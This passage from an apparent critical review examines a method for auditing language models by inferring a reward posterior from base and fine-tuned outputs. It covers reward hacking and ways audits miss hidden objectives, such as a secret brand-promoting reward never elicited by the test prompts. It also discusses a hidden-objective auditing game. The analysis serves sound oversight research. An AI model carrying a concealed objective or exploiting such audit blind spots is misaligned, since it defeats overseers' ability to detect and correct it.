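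The paper's strongest practical result is that an auditor can infer a usable reward from the texts of two models without seeing the classifier that trained one of them. But PPO used only the posterior mean, so the policies improved because the mean improved, and the width of the posterior had no effect on training. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, fitted to all the pairs at once, would also give a single set of weights and might have worked equally well.

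Bou and colleagues attribute the hacking to a posterior that was still too wide. If the rounds added precision at the steady rate estimated above, the typical weight's standard deviation fell by only about 4% between round one, which produced fragments, and round two, which didn't. An auditor could not have used such a small change as a warning. A direct test would train a policy on the first-round posterior's mean reward minus a penalty for uncertainty. If that policy wrote fluent text, the variances would have contained useful information about where the mean was wrong.

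If training on the inferred reward lowers toxicity as much as training on the true reward, that doesn't show that the two rewards are the same either. Many rewards would make a model less toxic, including the score from any other competent toxicity classifier.

### What the audit cannot see

If an auditor fixed all these problems and obtained a narrow, accurate posterior, it would show that only a small group of the linear rewards on the chosen features explains how the tuned model's texts differ from the base model's on the tested prompts. The posterior could still be narrow around a poor explanation, as with the two wrong candidates in the previous section.

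The comparison also removes whatever the two models have in common. If the base model already flattered its users and RLHF left this unchanged, the flattery would cancel out. The audit can therefore show what a stage of training changed, but not everything the finished model tends to do. It also requires the earlier model, which an outside auditor may not have.

Other objectives would go undetected because the prompts never elicit them. If developers had also rewarded the detoxified model for recommending one brand of medicine, the posterior could narrow round after round without any trace of that reward, because twenty-token continuations of toxic prompts would almost never mention medicine. Joselowitz and colleagues advise anyone auditing an unknown model to choose prompts that capture the property of interest, but the auditor has to suspect that property first. Similarly, Brown and colleagues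 caught the idle Atari policies only after adding demonstrations of idle play.

Both research groups knew their models had learned to avoid toxicity, and they chose their prompts and tests accordingly. A harder test would hide the objective from the auditors. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes an auditing game of this kind. In one technique, the model wrote both sides of a conversation, and the simulated user sometimes revealed information the assistant would not. An auditor who found a possible objective this way could then choose prompts where it should affect the model's choices, and use a reward posterior to test whether those choices support it.
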